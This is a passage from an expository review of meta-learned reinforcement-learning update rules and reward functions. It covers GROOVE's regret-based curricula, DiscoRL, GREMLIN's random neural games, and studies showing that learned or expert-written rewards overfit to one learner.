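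Oh and colleagues chose the final rule and the learner's hyperparameters by their results on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so Atari was not completely unseen. The other 55 games were a fair test of the rule itself, but when choosing among rules they had already favoured one that worked on Atari.

They also compared rules learned from three sets of training environments. The number of games above human level rose quickly as the sets grew, and delayed chains made a particularly large difference. Delayed chains plausibly teach a general skill because the rule has to connect an early action with a much later reward, as it often must in Atari games. But the sets differed in both the number and the kind of environments, so three results are too few to separate the two effects.

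### Choosing levels by regret

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*. They wrote a generator of grid-world levels that varies the grid's size, the walls, the starting position, the episode length and the objects. Objects differ in position, reward and their chances of reappearing or ending the episode. The researchers drew random sets of 1 to 1,024 levels, trained Learned Policy Gradient on each, and tested the resulting rules on four games from Min-Atar, a simplified version of Atari.

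Rules learned from larger sets of levels did better. Jackson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between the number of levels and the average return. The correlation was positive and significant in three of the four games and weak in the fourth. All the sets came from one generator, so they differed only in size. But a larger set is more likely to include rare levels, such as mazes with unusually long routes to an object, so part of the benefit may come from variety.

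The kind of level mattered too. Five hand-designed levels from the original work on Learned Policy Gradient gave better results than 64 random ones. The hand-designed levels emphasize chance and the problem of working out which action earned a reward. On one game, Asterix, they beat the full set of 1,024 random levels.

Designing levels by hand is slow, so Jackson and colleagues looked for an automatic way to find useful ones. Training on the levels where the rule gets the lowest return would not work, because the search would then collect impossible levels. They used regret instead:

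$$\text{Regret}(\theta, M) = V_M(\theta^*_M) - V_M(\theta)$$

Here $V_M(\theta)$ is the expected return on level $M$ of an agent that has trained there for a full lifetime under rule $\theta$, and $\theta^*_M$ is the best possible rule for that level. On an impossible level the best rule also fails, so the regret is zero and the level has no priority. Easy levels also have low regret, so the levels with high regret are those where a better rule would have helped.

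Nobody knows the best rule for each level, so Jackson and colleagues put a hand-designed algorithm in its place. They call the result algorithmic regret:

$$\text{Regret}^{\text{A2C}}(\theta, M) = V_M(\text{A2C}) - V_M(\theta)$$

A second agent trains on the same level with A2C, and the level's score is the difference between the two agents' final returns. The invented returns below show where this score matches true regret and where it does not.

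| Kind of level | Best policy | Best rule | A2C | Current rule | True regret | Algorithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable, not yet mastered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Solvable, but too hard to learn in one lifetime | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable, but not by A2C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The last row shows the main weakness. Algorithmic regret cannot distinguish levels that no rule could learn from levels that only A2C fails to learn. The second kind therefore gets no priority, even though those are the levels that could teach a rule to surpass A2C. The score is also noisy, so selecting the highest scores favours levels on which the A2C agent had a lucky run.

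The full method, GROOVE, uses the score to build a curriculum as the rule develops. It runs 512 lifetimes in parallel and computes a meta-gradient after every five updates, as before. When a lifetime ends, the program calculates the level's algorithmic regret and updates a buffer that holds up to 4,000 levels. The next lifetime has a 50% chance of replaying a level from the buffer, with high-regret levels given priority, and otherwise starts on a new random level. Training therefore keeps returning to levels that the rule handles badly, and the buffer changes as the rule improves.

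Jackson and colleagues first tested the score without the curriculum. They trained a rule to completion, ranked 10,000 unseen levels by its algorithmic regret, and trained new rules on the highest-ranked levels. At every set size, the new rules did better on Min-Atar than rules trained on the same number of random levels. The advantage shrank in larger sets, which had to include lower-ranked levels.

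On new grid worlds, the curriculum helped most on hard levels. Learned Policy Gradient fell short of 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE, while the two were about equal on the easier half. On Atari, GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and Learned Policy Gradient on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. Both rules had trained only on grid worlds, so the curriculum reduced overfitting without adding a new kind of environment. But both remained far below the best hand-designed algorithms, with aggregate Atari scores of about a tenth of human level.

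Results on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, were weaker. GROOVE was better on two of the four games tested, worse on one and equal on one. Jackson and colleagues tested only games that A2C could learn at all.

They also replaced algorithmic regret with other ways of scoring levels, but algorithmic regret gave the best result on all four Min-Atar games. Two scores based on errors in the agent's value estimates, which had worked well for choosing levels to train a single policy, significantly beat random selection on only one game. More surprisingly, optimal-policy regret, which compares the rule with the best possible policy, did significantly worse than algorithmic regret on all four. This score uses more information, since a grid world is small enough to compute the best policy exactly, but it ignores training time. In the table's third row it would be 1.0, the highest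 possible, so the curriculum would keep returning to a level from which the rule could learn nothing.

The choice of comparison algorithm also mattered. A2C worked better than PPO on every game, and both worked better than a random agent or an expert one. PPO is usually the stronger algorithm, but it did worse than A2C on these grid worlds, especially the hard ones. Jackson and colleagues add that Learned Policy Gradient can represent A2C's update but not PPO's, so it should be able to solve a level that A2C solves. Algorithmic regret may therefore work because A2C resembles the rule being trained. If so, it would be a poor guide for finding rules that learn differently.

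### From 57 games to 103

GROOVE was trained only on grid worlds because they run quickly. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, a successor to Learned Policy Gradient, trains on complete video games, which require more computation. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe two versions on *disco rl*, the web page for a paper in *Nature*. Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games, and Disco103 was trained on those games plus Procgen and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks.

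The rule again uses a backward LSTM, but its outputs are richer. Learned Policy Gradient produces a single number that pushes the chosen action's probability up or down, whereas DiscoRL outputs a full target policy. The agent also makes two kinds of prediction without a fixed meaning, $y(s)$ for each state and $z(s,a)$ for each action in a state. The learner minimizes

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat{\pi}, \pi_\phi) + D(\hat{y}, y_\phi) + D(\hat{z}, z_\phi) + L_{\text{aux}}\right]$$

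where $D$ measures the distance between a target and the agent's output. $L_{\text{aux}}$ covers two further outputs that do have a fixed meaning, one of which estimates the value of each action.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, higher than any published hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. It comes from the training games, so evidence about overfitting has to come from the other benchmarks.

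| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | In training set; 13.86 | In training set; similar score |
| Procgen | Unseen; beat published methods | In training set; higher score |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | In training set; higher score |
| Crafter | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack | Unseen; third place on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Unseen; higher score |
| Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero, a leading planning algorithm |

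Disco57 transferred to Procgen, and it placed third in NetHack, a complex dungeon game, without rewards or subtasks designed for that game. It therefore did not severely overfit to Atari. Disco103 did better on Procgen and DMLab-30, but that could reflect training on them. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban allow a fairer comparison because neither search included them. Disco103 did better on all three while scoring about the same on Atari, which is the strongest evidence that a wider set of training tasks reduces meta-overfitting.

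However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks. The search for Disco57 used 128 agents and 1,024 processor cores for 64 hours, and the search for Disco103 used 206 agents and 2,048 cores for 60 hours. Computing time per game was almost the same, at about 1,150 and 1,190 core-hours. But Disco103 had nearly twice the total computation, along with more games and new kinds of game, and Oh, Kemaev and colleagues credit both the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and the total amount of experience. The benchmarks are also similar, since they are games with a fixed list of possible actions. According to the summary, continuous control and robotics remain untested.

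Tests by an outside researcher suggest that the wider training set did not make Disco103 better everywhere. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, compared it with standard algorithms on small tasks. On a version of the ball-catching game Catch that never resets, Disco103 earned 0.94 of the maximum reward rate on a normalized scale, against 0.77 for DQN, which estimates the value of each action. On Tracking, another task without resets, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. In DeepSea, where the agent must find a single distant reward, Disco103, DQN and A2C all reached the same depth before most of their runs began to fail.

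Luo also changed the units of reward, which leaves the task the same. On Catch, Disco103 kept at least 80% of the normalized score when rewards were anywhere from a thousandth to a thousand times their usual size. The rule carries a memory between updates over a lifetime, and resetting this memory after every update removed the lower half of that range. On a longer version of Catch, the range was only half as wide even with the memory intact. Training on 103 games therefore produced a general way of coping with unfamiliar reward sizes, but the range of sizes it could handle depended on the task.

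In another test, Luo reversed the effect of the agent's actions partway through training. Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN, but when Luo gave both the same amount of stored experience, DQN was slightly ahead. Disco103's apparent advantage came from the old data in DQN's larger store, not from a better rule.

### Random neural games

Human-designed games are limited in number, and collecting more is expensive. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tried to replace them with random neural networks, which can supply new games without limit. The experiment used DiscoRL's search procedure with sixteen of these network-generated games.

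In each game the state is a list of 32 numbers between −1 and 1. The agent has four actions, and every episode lasts exactly 128 steps. A network with random, fixed weights takes the state, the action and sometimes noise, and proposes a new state. The game then moves part of the way there. The reward at each step is

$$r_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq \pi_{\text{anchor}}(s_t)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f(s_{t+1})$$

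The first term subtracts half a point whenever the agent departs from a hidden strategy, $\pi_{\text{anchor}}$, which is another random network. The second term adds a random score $f$, between −1 and 1, for the state that follows. An agent can do well by learning to copy the hidden strategy, but it can sometimes score higher by departing from it, because doing so leads to better states.

Many random games offer nothing to learn, so Gaspard screened them. A game passed if Double DQN learned to beat both the best constant action and the best repeating sequence of actions in a short training run. From the first 48 games that passed, Gaspard chose the eight with the largest advantage over these simple policies, four in which Double DQN also beat the hidden strategy, and four at random.

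The search ran for 224.8 million steps. Gaspard then froze the rule and trained new agents with it for 4 million steps each on 26 games: the 16 training games, four unused games that had passed the same screening, and six human-designed tasks. The trained rule beat its random starting point on all 26 but scored lower than DQN on 25.

The size of the shortfall depended heavily on the kind of game. On the training games, the rule closed between 88% and 98% of the gap between random play and DQN, depending on how Gaspard had selected them. On the four unused random games it closed 96%, so it had hardly overfitted to the sixteen particular games. The results were very different on the six human-designed tasks. The table shows average returns over five agents, and the last column is the share of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN that training closed.

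| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN | Gap closed by GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −227.1 | −97.2 | −82.5 | 65% |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 47.4 | 93.7 | 188.2 | 62% |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 27% |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 178.1 | 219.8 | 297.1 | 19% |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 281.9 | 873.6 | 409.0 | 49% |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 189.5 | 440.5 | 388.5 | 37% |

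The average in the last column is 43%, less than half the figure for unused random games. The baselines differ slightly, but the untrained rule was no better than random play on the training games. Individual results were also unreliable. On Space Invaders, three of the five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two scored well below the untrained rule.

Disco103 shows the reverse pattern. It beat GREMLIN on five of the six human-designed tasks, but GREMLIN had the higher average on nine of its own sixteen training games. The second result is weak evidence because only two agents per game trained under each rule. Still, a rule from a small experiment would be unlikely to match one from 103 games anywhere unless the kind of training task mattered. Disco103 was also at a disadvantage in this test because its agents had 4 million steps and small networks that read the console's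 memory, whereas DeepMind's Atari agents had 200 million steps and large networks that read images.

Gaspard offers several explanations for the poor transfer, one of which is that the random games are too narrow. They give a reward at every step, and the agent's actions never end an episode, so a rule can do well on them with little ability to connect an action to a distant result. In Acrobot, by contrast, the agent controls a two-link pendulum and receives a penalty at every step until it has built up enough momentum to reach a target height. The slow progress on Acrobot fits this explanation. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never reached the target, though four of five had learned to by 4 million.

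Another explanation is that meta-training was too short. Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps to reach its best form, roughly 150 times as many as GREMLIN had, although its agents had to learn from images. Short meta-training probably isn't the whole explanation, because an unfinished rule should also have done poorly on the unused random games, and GREMLIN did well on them. But those games may be too easy to reveal its weaknesses. On the four training games in which Double DQN had beaten the hidden strategy, GREMLIN had closed only 74% of the gap after 500,000 steps, when DQN had already closed 99%. With eight times as many steps, GREMLIN almost caught up. A slow rule can look nearly as good as a fast one if both have time to finish, but on harder tasks its slowness would lower the final score. More meta-training might correct this even without new kinds of game.

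Gaspard ran the search only once. The gain over the untrained rule is too consistent to be luck in the evaluation, but another search might produce a much better or worse rule. The comparison with DQN is also biased, because screening with Double DQN favours games that suit DQN. This could explain part of DQN's lead on the random games but none of it on the human-designed ones. The results suggest that narrow tasks are the main reason for the drop between random and human-designed games, and that short meta-training probably contributed.

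### Number of tasks and kind of tasks

Training on more tasks of the same kind helps. Jackson and colleagues' test with random levels shows this most clearly, because the number of levels grew while the generator stayed the same. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that prompts for language models that design algorithms also improve when researchers tune them on more tasks. But five well-chosen levels helped more than 64 random ones, and GREMLIN's rule transferred almost perfectly to new games from its own family and poorly to others.

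Theory gives a reason to expect this. Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between average return on $n$ training tasks and expected return on new ones, for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\|Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2I(\theta; M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\phi_i; M_i|\theta)}\,\right]$$

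$P$ is the distribution of training tasks, $Q$ is the distribution of new tasks, and $D(P\|Q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The middle term reflects how much information the learned rule $\theta$ contains about the particular training tasks $M_1, \dots, M_n$. It shrinks as $n$ grows, unless that information grows proportionally. The last term averages how much information each agent's parameters $\phi_i$ contain about its own task, so adding tasks does not in itself reduce it.

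The first term does not depend on $n$. Since the largest possible return is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, a divergence of 0.02 allows a gap of 20% of that maximum, however many tasks the search used. At a divergence of 0.5, the term equals the maximum, so the bound no longer restricts the gap. If the training tasks include any that could never occur in $Q$, the divergence is infinite. Grid worlds and Atari games have no tasks in common, so the theorem does not guarantee that Learned Policy Gradient would transfer between them, although it did. The bound is useful for separating the sources of error, but it does not predict how well a rule will transfer, because two tasks can look entirely different and still pose the same learning problem.

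Liu also uses a related bound for supervised learning to consider the case where the new tasks are a small part of a broad training set. Adding tasks that have little to do with the target can make that bound worse, so variety alone does not guarantee better performance. A worse bound does not prove worse performance, however, and adding a broad range of tasks helped Disco103.

Training tasks can also vary in one respect but not in another. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to new tasks without a learned update rule, varied the layout of a grid world separately from its reward function. It found that more variety in either one improved generalization, but closing the gap between training and test performance required a diverse mixture of both. For learned update rules, there would be more to vary, including the delay before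 rewards, their size and frequency, and the length of an episode.

How far a rule should be expected to generalize is partly a matter of judgment. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) also trained learned algorithms on random grid worlds, but left the results out of its main text. Some test tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid, were so different from grid worlds that the paper treats any conclusions as questionable. Failure on such different tasks is weak evidence that a rule has overfitted in a way that matters in practice.

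Outside grid worlds, it is still unknown whether the number or the kind of training tasks matters more, because the larger experiments changed both together or changed neither. Gaspard proposes testing part of this question directly by running two searches with the same screening and the same total number of steps, where one reuses a fixed set of random games and the other constantly receives new ones. If the rule from the second search did no better on human-designed tasks, more games from that generator would not be enough, and the generator would have to change.

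## Rewards and losses fitted to one learner

A search for a reward or loss function can cover thousands of varied tasks and still use the same learner for all of them. The function it selects is then fitted to that learner. Some of this fit is intended, because the search is meant to find a function that gets better results from the learner than the designer's own objective would. The fit becomes a problem when someone changes the algorithm, the network or the settings but keeps the old function.

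### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

In a grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, Singh and colleagues found that a penalty for thirst helped the agent eat more. A Q-learning agent has to learn from experience that drinking makes eating possible, and the penalty gives it useful feedback sooner. An agent that could work this out immediately would not need the penalty.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, also argue that a suitable reward can make up for an agent's limits. Such a reward may therefore lose its value, or do harm, once those limits are gone.

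In an invented example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor, five steps from food. Eating earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. The agent plans only three steps ahead, so at the start it has no reason to move towards the food. The designer then adds a reward of 0.3 for every step the agent spends on a marker two steps along the corridor. The agent now walks to the marker. From there it can reach the food in three steps and earn 1, while waiting three steps would earn only 0.9, so it continues to the food and eats once every five steps.

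The bonus that helped the weaker planner stops an agent that plans ten steps ahead from ever eating. From the marker, this agent's best plan that leaves at once earns 2.9, while waiting seven steps and then walking to the food earns 3.1. The agent therefore waits, makes a new plan at the next step, and waits again. Under the plain reward for food, it would have eaten every five steps.

One way round this is to change the reward as the agent changes. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime, using the agent's experience and knowledge of its structure. The reward can then continue to suit the agent as it changes, but it is also fitted even more closely to that agent.

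A reward can also correct errors in the learning algorithm. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, present a method called BARFI for designers who have a reliable primary reward and an uncertain hint about how to solve the task. BARFI learns how to combine the two, and it also learns the discount factor $\gamma'$ that the learner will use. Its outer problem is

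$$\max_{r,\,\gamma'} \; F(\mathcal{A}(r,\gamma')) - \lambda\gamma'$$

where $F$ is the return under the primary reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large discount factors. With a small $\gamma'$ the learner hardly looks ahead, so a reward can score well only if it indicates almost immediately which actions are good.

The error in question comes from a common shortcut in policy-gradient methods. If $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards, the correct gradient and the one that most programs use are

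$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\, G_t\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\, G_t\right]$$

The shortcut drops the factor $\gamma^t$, which gives later actions too much weight and can lead to a worse policy. Gupta and colleagues prove that some reward and discount factor make the shortcut produce the correct gradient. Setting $\gamma' = 0$ gives one solution:

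$$r(s,a) = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t P_t(s,a)\, q_t(s,a)}{\sum_t P_t(s,a)}$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and $q_t(s,a)$ is the expected return from that point. The reward now contains the missing factor.

This solution depends on the learner in two ways. First, $P_t$ and $q_t$ describe the current policy, so the reward is correct only for that policy and has to change as the policy improves. Second, the solution is correct only if the algorithm contains the error. An algorithm that already includes $\gamma^t$ would apply the factor twice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that occurs only at step 100 would then have a weight of 0.13 instead of 0.37.

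Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for off-policy learning, where an agent learns from data that another policy collected. Exact corrections for the difference between the policies multiply many probability ratios. The product can grow quickly (ten ratios of 2 give 1,024), which is why many algorithms leave out most of the ratios. A learned reward can make up for the omission, but only for one pair of policies.

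These proofs show that a suitable reward exists, but BARFI may not find it. The main experiments test whether BARFI can ignore a bad hint. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the hint rewarded actions from a policy known to be poor. BARFI scored 475.5, against 9.0 for a learner that simply added the hint to the primary reward. With a good hint, simple addition did slightly better, scoring 498.9 against BARFI's 487.2. These comparisons don't show how BARFI's rewards would work with a different algorithm.

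### How far rankings change between learners

Booth and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reward that suits one learner suits another. They used a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes, in which the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The score is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns a number to each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

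They trained Q-learning agents under each of 5,196 rewards, with ten runs of 2,000 episodes for each reward in each setting. The standard setting had a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05. The variations were discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.25. The score counted all the eating during training, so it reflected how fast the agent learned as well as how well it behaved at the end.

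A second experiment compared Q-learning with A2C, PPO and Double DQN, which use neural networks. Training an agent with these takes minutes, so Booth and colleagues used only 107 rewards, all written by people and correct for the easier layouts of the grid. Each run lasted 5,000 episodes.

They tested three hypotheses:

- A reward that works well in one learning context can work badly in another.
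- The best reward in one context can be worse than another reward elsewhere.
- The ranking of rewards in one context is unrelated to their ranking in another.

The third is the strongest, because a few striking reversals could occur even if most rewards kept their rank. The test used Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

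| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and Double DQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| Double DQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
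| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A tau of 0.11 means a change of learning rate leaves about 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings from PPO and A2C agree most, which makes sense because both are policy-gradient methods with a value estimate. But Double DQN and Q-learning are also closely related, and their rankings show no agreement.

These figures understate how well the rankings agree, because each score averages only ten runs and noise lowers the correlation between two rankings even if the true values agree perfectly. Comparing two sets of ten runs under identical settings would show how high tau could be. The comparisons between algorithms also have a margin of error of about ±0.13 for 107 rewards, so they rule out a strong correlation but not a weak one.

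To deal with noise in their tests of the other two hypotheses, Booth and colleagues took the rewards whose scores had differed most under each change of setting and ran 1,000 more training runs for each. Every difference remained. For example, a reward of (−1, −1, −1, 0.1) gave about 47 fed steps per episode with a discount of 0.8 and 6 with 0.99.

The largest difference between algorithms shrank in new runs. Under a reward of (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), Double DQN averaged 46 fed steps per episode in the first ten runs, and A2C averaged almost none. In the 30 new runs, the averages were 28 and 3. The gap was real, but Booth and colleagues had selected it for its size, so part of the original gap was due to chance.

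To test the second hypothesis, they took the top rewards from each setting and ran them 1,000 times in the others. The table gives the average number of fed steps per episode, with a margin of about ±4 steps. A dash marks a combination they did not repeat.

| Reward | Why selected | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.8 | Discount 0.5 | Learning rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) | Best at 0.99 | 49 | 54 | 50 | 27 |
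| (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5) | Second at 0.99 | 50 | 41 | 5 | 31 |
| (−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5) | Best at 0.8 | 41 | 44 | – | – |
| (−1, −1, 0, 1) | Best at 0.5 | 30 | – | 49 | – |
| (−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05) | Best at learning rate 0.25 | 44 | – | – | 38 |

The best reward for one setting beat the top three from another in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involve the reward in the first row. At a discount of 0.5, it matched the reward chosen for that setting, and at 0.8 it did clearly better, with 54 fed steps against 44. The reward chosen for 0.8 had ranked first among 5,196 candidates partly because of lucky runs.

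The first two rows show that rewards with similar scores in the search context can perform very differently in another. Both gave about 50 fed steps at a discount of 0.99, but at 0.5 the first still gave 50 and the second gave 5. This is probably because the second reward makes being hungry slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty (−0.1 against −0.05), so drinking immediately lowers the agent's reward. With a discount of 0.5, an agent that never drinks expects a total of −0.05 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.1. An agent that drinks and then walks five steps to food expects about −0.18, because food that far away counts for almost nothing. The agent therefore does better by staying thirsty, which prevents it from eating. At 0.99, the later reward from food easily outweighs the immediate drop from drinking.

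Changing the discount can therefore change which behaviour is best under a given reward. The learning rate affects only how the agent learns, not which behaviour is best, so the learning-rate results are clearer evidence that a reward is fitted to one learner. The reward in the first row was robust to every discount tested, but when the learning rate rose to 0.25, the number of fed steps under it fell from 49 to 27, while another reward gave 38 at that rate.

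The best reward differed between the two algorithms in five of the six pairs compared. The exception was PPO and A2C. For both, none of the 106 other rewards that people had written improved on the plain task reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise.

Differences of this size can distort research on algorithms. If a reward was tuned with every component of an algorithm in place, removing one component may lower performance only because the reward no longer fits. A researcher could mistake that drop for evidence that the component was useful. Booth and colleagues recommend specifying a reward twice, once to define the task and once as a setting of the learner. Automated searches usually choose a reward first and then tune the network under it, and they suggest that searching for both together could work better.

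### Rewards written by experts

People still write most rewards and adjust them by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward this way, and 15 had started at least partly from a reward that someone else had written. People often reuse a reward with a different learner, usually without a new search.

To see how people choose rewards, the researchers gave 30 experts an hour each to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each expert tried combinations of reward, algorithm and settings, looked at the results, and submitted a final choice. On average, they tried 4.1 different rewards. All but one added guidance to the plain task reward, although every available algorithm could learn without it.

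Of the 30 final rewards, 16 (53%) failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for each reward and checked whether an agent following it ate as much as one following the best policy for the task. Twenty-five rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 still passed when they were in opposite corners.

One expert's reward of (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1) illustrates the problem. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. In this expert's four-by-four grid, food can be three or nine steps away. At three steps, the agent does better by walking to the food, eating until thirsty and returning, which earns an average of about 0.62 per step. At nine steps, even a trip on which the agent reaches the food before getting thirsty earns only about 0.48 per step, so it does better by staying at the water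 and never eating.

The reward values look sensible if they only rank the four states from worst to best, and 83% of the experts described roughly that approach. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Such a reward is wrong for any good learner, so this fault is different from overfitting. It can go unnoticed with a weak learner that never finds the behaviour that earns more total reward.

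The overfitting figure is less certain. Booth and colleagues took the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct for the easiest layout. For each expert, they retrained agents on every reward the expert had tried, using A2C, PPO and Double DQN with standard settings. In 15 of the 22 cases (68%), a rejected reward beat the submitted one by at least four fed steps per episode with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward gave 28 fed steps under Double DQN, compared with 0.2 for the submitted reward.

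This measure makes overfitting easy to find, because a clear loss in any one of about nine comparisons (about three rejected rewards per expert, each tested with three algorithms) was enough to count the final reward as overfit. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfit their rewards. Neither measure used the expert's own algorithm and settings, so they can't show whether the final reward suited that learner or was a poor choice made after an unlucky run.

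In a small grid world, researchers can try thousands of rewards, repeat important comparisons 1,000 times and calculate the best policy almost exactly. The results show that a reward's success can depend strongly on the learner, even when the reward consists of only four numbers and ignores the agent's position. But they come from one task, in which the agent must keep leaving the food to drink, and they don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. A long reward program has more ways to fit a learner's peculiarities, while a search that scores only the final policy might find more agreement between learners because it would not penalize rewards that work slowly.

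### Rewards that cannot train a new agent

A reward may fail even with the same algorithm and settings if the agent has to start again from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this in rewards learned from preferences. No outer score selected these rewards. Instead, a reward model was fitted to comparisons between short pieces of behaviour, under the assumption that

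$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

where $R(\sigma)$ is the total reward in segment $\sigma$. If one segment earns 2 points more than another, for example, the model expects people to prefer it 88% of the time. McKinney and colleagues generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could later check how well each agent had really done.

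An agent, which McKinney and colleagues call the sampler, trains under the current reward model and produces new behaviour. New comparisons then improve the reward model, and the cycle repeats. The usual test of the method is how well the sampler performs. McKinney and colleagues instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from random initial parameters.

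The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each run of reward learning had 50 rounds and 2,000 comparisons between 50-step segments. The sampler's total training varied from one million to eight million steps (20,000 to 160,000 per round). For each training budget, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five relearners under each. The algorithm and its settings stayed the same.

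With more training, the samplers improved but the relearners got worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that this was because of which segments were compared. With eight million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between segments of good running. With one million, the segments ranged from bad to good. A reward model trained mostly on good running may judge good running accurately but give poor guidance to a learner starting from scratch. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing only the comparisons.

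Another cause appeared in a grid world with an inside and an outside half, joined by a narrow gap. The agent earned its reward by staying inside. Samplers rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about that half, and the reward model sometimes gave high values to places there. Over 20 runs, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

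Averaging five reward models removed the failures. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. Separately trained models tend to make different errors on inputs they have not seen, so their average has fewer extreme values. If the errors were independent, averaging five models would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 55%.

In a simpler ten-by-ten grid, however, relearners did about as well as their samplers or slightly better, no matter how long the samplers had trained. By one measure, the learned rewards moved further from the true reward after 400,000 steps, but this did no visible harm.

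How much of this applies to rewards chosen by an outer score depends on how the search trains its learners. Booth and colleagues started a new agent for every run, so a reward that could not train an agent from scratch would have scored badly. The risk is greater if the outer loop keeps changing the reward while the same agent keeps learning. BARFI can save time by starting each round of inner training from the previous round's policy. Its final reward may then work only for an agent already trained on earlier rewards, and a high outer score would not rule this out.

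The reward can also be wrong in parts of the environment that no learner entered during the search, even if the search trained thousands of new agents. The reward in those parts has no effect on the outer score, so it can take any value.

### Rewards that transferred

Zheng and colleagues learned rewards that carried over to other kinds of agent, and their training method should reduce each reward's dependence on any one agent. Each lifetime began with a random policy and a new task, 64 lifetimes ran in parallel, and the outer loop updated the reward 200,000 times. The reward was a recurrent network that received the agent's whole history, so the rewards it gave could change as the agent learned.

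The transfer tests used a task called Random ABC. A five-by-five room contains three objects, and reaching any of them ends the episode. The objects' values are drawn at random at the start of each lifetime and stay fixed for 50 episodes. A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent that always chose C would earn 0.25 per episode on average, whereas one that always chose the better of A and C would earn about 0.40. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C in the first few episodes and then go to whichever was worth more, and it kept them away from B.

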